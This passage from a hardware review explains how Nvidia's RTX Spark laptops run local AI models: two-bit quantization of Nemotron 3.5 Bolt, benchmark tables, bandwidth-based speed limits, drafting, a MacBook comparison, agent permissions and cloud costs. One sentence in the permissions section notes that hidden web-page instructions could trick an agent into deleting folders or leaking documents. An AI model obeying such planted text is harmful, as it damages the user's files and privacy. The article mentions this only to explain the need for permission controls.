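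Nvidia then cut the experts to about 2 bits per parameter and kept most other layers at 4.5 or 8.5 bits. Precision this low would normally damage a model badly, so Nvidia trained the two-bit model to imitate the 16-bit one on about 26 billion tokens to recover some of the lost quality. Nvidia found that a large model with two-bit parameters performed better than a smaller model with more bits per parameter in the same amount of memory.

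The table gives some of Nvidia's results. Higher scores are better, and all the models except the finished Bolt used 16-bit parameters.

| Test | Nemotron 3.5 Super | Bolt before two-bit storage | Finished Bolt | Qwen3.6 35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 61.9 | 53.9 | 51.0 | 44.4 |
| BrowseComp (research on the web) | 71.5 | 70.0 | 66.8 | 48.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 90.8 | 88.8 | 86.4 | 83.4 |
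| SciCode (scientific programming) | 47.3 | 44.5 | 41.0 | 35.3 |
| AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 26.0 | 21.8 | 16.9 | 19.5 |

Two-bit storage lowered Bolt's score by 2.4 to 4.9 points on 11 of Nvidia's 14 tests. The largest drop was in factual knowledge, where the finished model gave over 20% fewer correct answers than the 16-bit version and did worse than Qwen, which has less than half as many parameters. Four-bit storage can affect scores much less. The two test scores IntuitionLabs lists for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning each changed by less than half a point between the 16-bit and NVFP4 versions.

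Bolt still looks like a good choice for agents, which can look up facts but need to plan and use tools well. However, Nvidia chose the tests and the models to compare Bolt with. Its table of scores leaves out Qwen3.8 27B, which is in its speed tests and needs less memory. On MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, Nvidia gives Bolt 52.2 and Qwen3.6 51.2, but Qwen3.6's previously reported score was 62.8, which Nvidia says it couldn't reproduce.

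Bolt did less well in Bartlett's own test, where it only tied with the comparison model at classifying requests. But the test covered only 47 requests and one kind of task, so it is weak evidence of how well Bolt would work as an agent.

### What limits writing speed

Because the chip rereads the parameters it uses for every token, the memory's bandwidth sets an upper limit on writing speed:

bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token = maximum tokens per second

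The N1X has a memory bandwidth of up to about 300 GB/s. The 600 GB/s in some descriptions of RTX Spark is the speed of the link between the CPU and GPU, not of the memory.

An ordinary, or "dense", model uses all its parameters for every token. With 120 billion parameters at 4.5 bits, it would have to read 67.5 GB each time:

300 ÷ 67.5 ≈ 4.4 tokens per second

Nemotron 3.5 Super has as many parameters but uses only 12 billion for each token. At 4.5 bits, that is 6.75 GB:

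300 ÷ 6.75 ≈ 44 tokens per second

The mixture-of-experts model could be about ten times as fast. It doesn't need less memory, though, because all its experts have to stay loaded in case the next token requires different ones.

Drafting can raise the speed above this limit. A small second model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks all the predictions in one pass. Reading the parameters takes most of the time, so checking several tokens takes only slightly longer than generating one. The main model keeps the predictions it accepts and corrects the first one it rejects. If it accepts four tokens in a pass, it reads its parameters once instead of four times.

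Reading a prompt is much faster than writing an answer, because the GPU can process many of the prompt's tokens at once. Bartlett's graphics card read about 1,600 tokens per second but wrote only 90. Computing power matters more for reading, so the N1X's Tensor Cores are particularly useful for agents that read long documents or large amounts of code.

### Speeds measured on RTX Spark

Nvidia tested four models on a 128 GB Surface Laptop Ultra. All four used drafting, and all except Bolt used roughly four-bit parameters. The speed test used programming tasks. A second test measured how long the laptop took to replay recorded agent sessions.

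| Model | Parameters used per token | Estimated limit without drafting | Measured speed with drafting | Agent sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 4 billion | 133 tokens/s | 100.6 tokens/s | 8.0 minutes |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 3 billion | 178 tokens/s | 96.6 tokens/s | 7.6 minutes |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B | 9 billion | 63 tokens/s | 84.0 tokens/s | 10.0 minutes |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 20 tokens/s | 28.3 tokens/s | 17.4 minutes |

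The estimated limits assume a bandwidth of 300 GB/s and 4.5 bits per parameter, except for Bolt, which needs a separate calculation. Most of the layers it uses for every token have more than two bits per parameter. Those layers take up about 4.4 GB in total, and the nine experts chosen in each expert layer add roughly 0.4 GB:

300 ÷ 4.8 ≈ 63 tokens per second

The results broadly fit the rule. Qwen3.8 27B, a dense model, was by far the slowest, even though Bolt has almost three times as many parameters. Drafting let both models exceed their estimated limits. The two fastest models stayed below theirs. They read so little data for each token that other work probably takes up more of the time. Some of their layers may also have more than 4.5 bits per parameter.

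Bolt will probably be slower for many other tasks. Code is fairly predictable, so the drafting model guesses it well. In a separate Nvidia test, Bolt produced about 5.2 tokens per pass for code but only 3.4 for creative writing. If everything else stayed the same, its speed for a short story would be:

84 × 3.4 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 55 tokens per second

Speed also depends on the software. Unsloth's program uses a different type of drafting model by default, which Nvidia estimates produces about 12 percent fewer tokens per pass in agent work.

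Even 28 tokens per second is faster than most people read. The difference in speed is more noticeable with agents and with models that write out long reasoning before they answer. At Nvidia's measured speeds, 5,000 tokens of reasoning would take Qwen3.8 about three minutes and Bolt about one.

StorageReview's independent test of Qwen3.8 27B is consistent with the rule, although it used an RTX Spark desktop, the ASUS ProArt GR1X. According to Voltgrid News, the fastest machine for a single user was a Corsair at 19.8 tokens per second, so the ASUS must also have been within the estimated limit of 20. However, it is unclear how many bits per parameter StorageReview used.

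Tom's Hardware's *We test the RTX Spark Superchip in Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra* considered local AI a greater strength of the chip than games.

All of Nvidia's laptop results are from the most expensive Surface. A model that fits in 32 GB shouldn't run slower just because the laptop has less memory, but the cheaper laptops may have the lower-end N1X chip or a tighter power limit. Either would slow prompt reading and image generation more than text generation, provided the lower-end chip has the same memory bandwidth, which is unclear.

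### Compared with a MacBook Pro

The fastest MacBook Pro should write text faster than an N1X laptop. *NVIDIA DGX Spark vs Apple Silicon* (Aleinikov, 2026) lists a memory bandwidth of 614 GB/s for Apple's chip, apparently the M5 Max. That is about twice the N1X's bandwidth, so the maximum speed for a dense 27-billion-parameter model would be about 40 tokens per second instead of 20.

Images and video are different because an image model typically applies the same parameters to thousands of small patches of a picture at once, so the GPU does a lot of calculation for each gigabyte it reads. Nvidia's Tensor Cores should help much more here, which fits the Surface's large lead over an M5 Pro MacBook Pro in the video test that Microsoft paid for. It is unclear how the Surface compares with an M5 Max at this work, or how many seconds an RTX Spark laptop needs for a typical image.

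Someone who mainly wants a fast chatbot or programming assistant may therefore be better off with an M5 Max, if it has enough memory for the model. RTX Spark makes more sense for generating images and video, and for work that needs CUDA.

### Agents, permissions and PAIR

At launch, Nvidia advertised guided installers for six agents: GitHub Copilot, Hermes, OpenClaw, Perplexity, Pi and WorkBuddy. Users can set them up without typing commands, which removes one of the main obstacles for non-programmers. Perplexity's Windows version is fairly new. Before the laptops went on sale, an Nvidia post described one-click setup with a specially trained version of Qwen3.8 27B, but Perplexity was still working on Windows support.

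An agent installed on the laptop may still use a model in a data center, as GitHub Copilot normally does. After installing an agent, buyers who care about privacy or cloud costs need to check which model it uses.

Agents also need limits on what they can do. An agent with access to files and programs could delete a folder or send a private document to the wrong person, either by mistake or because hidden instructions on a web page tricked it. Nvidia's OpenShell and Microsoft's Execution Containers let users control an agent's permissions. An agent that organizes photos, for instance, shouldn't need access to tax records. These controls are useful for local agents too, because running a model at home doesn't make its decisions safer. It is unclear how strict the default settings are.

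Nvidia also offers "skills", which let compatible agents operate some of its software. An agent could adjust the sound or camera effects in Nvidia Broadcast during a live stream, or process a batch of recorded clips.

PAIR lets an RTX Spark computer run AI models for other Windows, Linux and macOS computers on a home network. A family could buy one machine with a lot of memory and use its models from several cheaper laptops. The RTX Spark machine has to stay on and connected, so PAIR suits a desktop better than a laptop someone takes to work.

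Several people can share a model fairly efficiently, because the chip can use the parameters it has just read for more than one conversation. In StorageReview's test, the ASUS desktop generated a total of 40 tokens per second across eight simultaneous requests, the most of any machine in the comparison. Each request received only about 5 tokens per second, which would be acceptable for short answers but frustrating for programming.

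### Local models or the cloud

Cloud models are still the better choice for most difficult work. The strongest models are available only from data centers, and even openly available models often lose some quality to fit on a laptop. Bolt, for example, scores 11 points lower on command-line tasks than Nemotron 3.5 Super, which itself fits on a 128 GB laptop at four bits. An agent that fails more often can also waste its owner's time, which may cost more than a cloud subscription.

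The financial case for local AI is weak for most people. Nvidia has advertised its computers as a way to run personal agents "privately and for free", but the owner still has to pay for the computer and a little electricity. Bolt's measured speed gives an idea of what that buys. Writing without a break for an hour, it would produce about 300,000 tokens:

84 × 3,600 ≈ 302,000 tokens

If a cloud provider charged $1 per million tokens for a similar open model, an hour of the laptop's output would be worth about 30 cents. The laptop would have to generate text for roughly 3,300 hours to recover each $1,000 of its price. The provider would also charge for input text, which can be a large part of an agent's bill, but even if that tripled the savings, recovering $1,000 would take about 1,100 hours.

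Privacy is a better reason to run models locally, but agents weaken this advantage when they use online services. Nvidia's own BrowseComp test relied on Exa, an outside web search service, so the search terms left the computer even if the model ran locally. Someone with confidential work should block the agent's internet access or at least limit it to approved sites.

Splitting tasks between the laptop and the cloud, as Microsoft recommends, will make the most sense for many owners. This works best if the software needs the owner's approval before it sends anything to the cloud.
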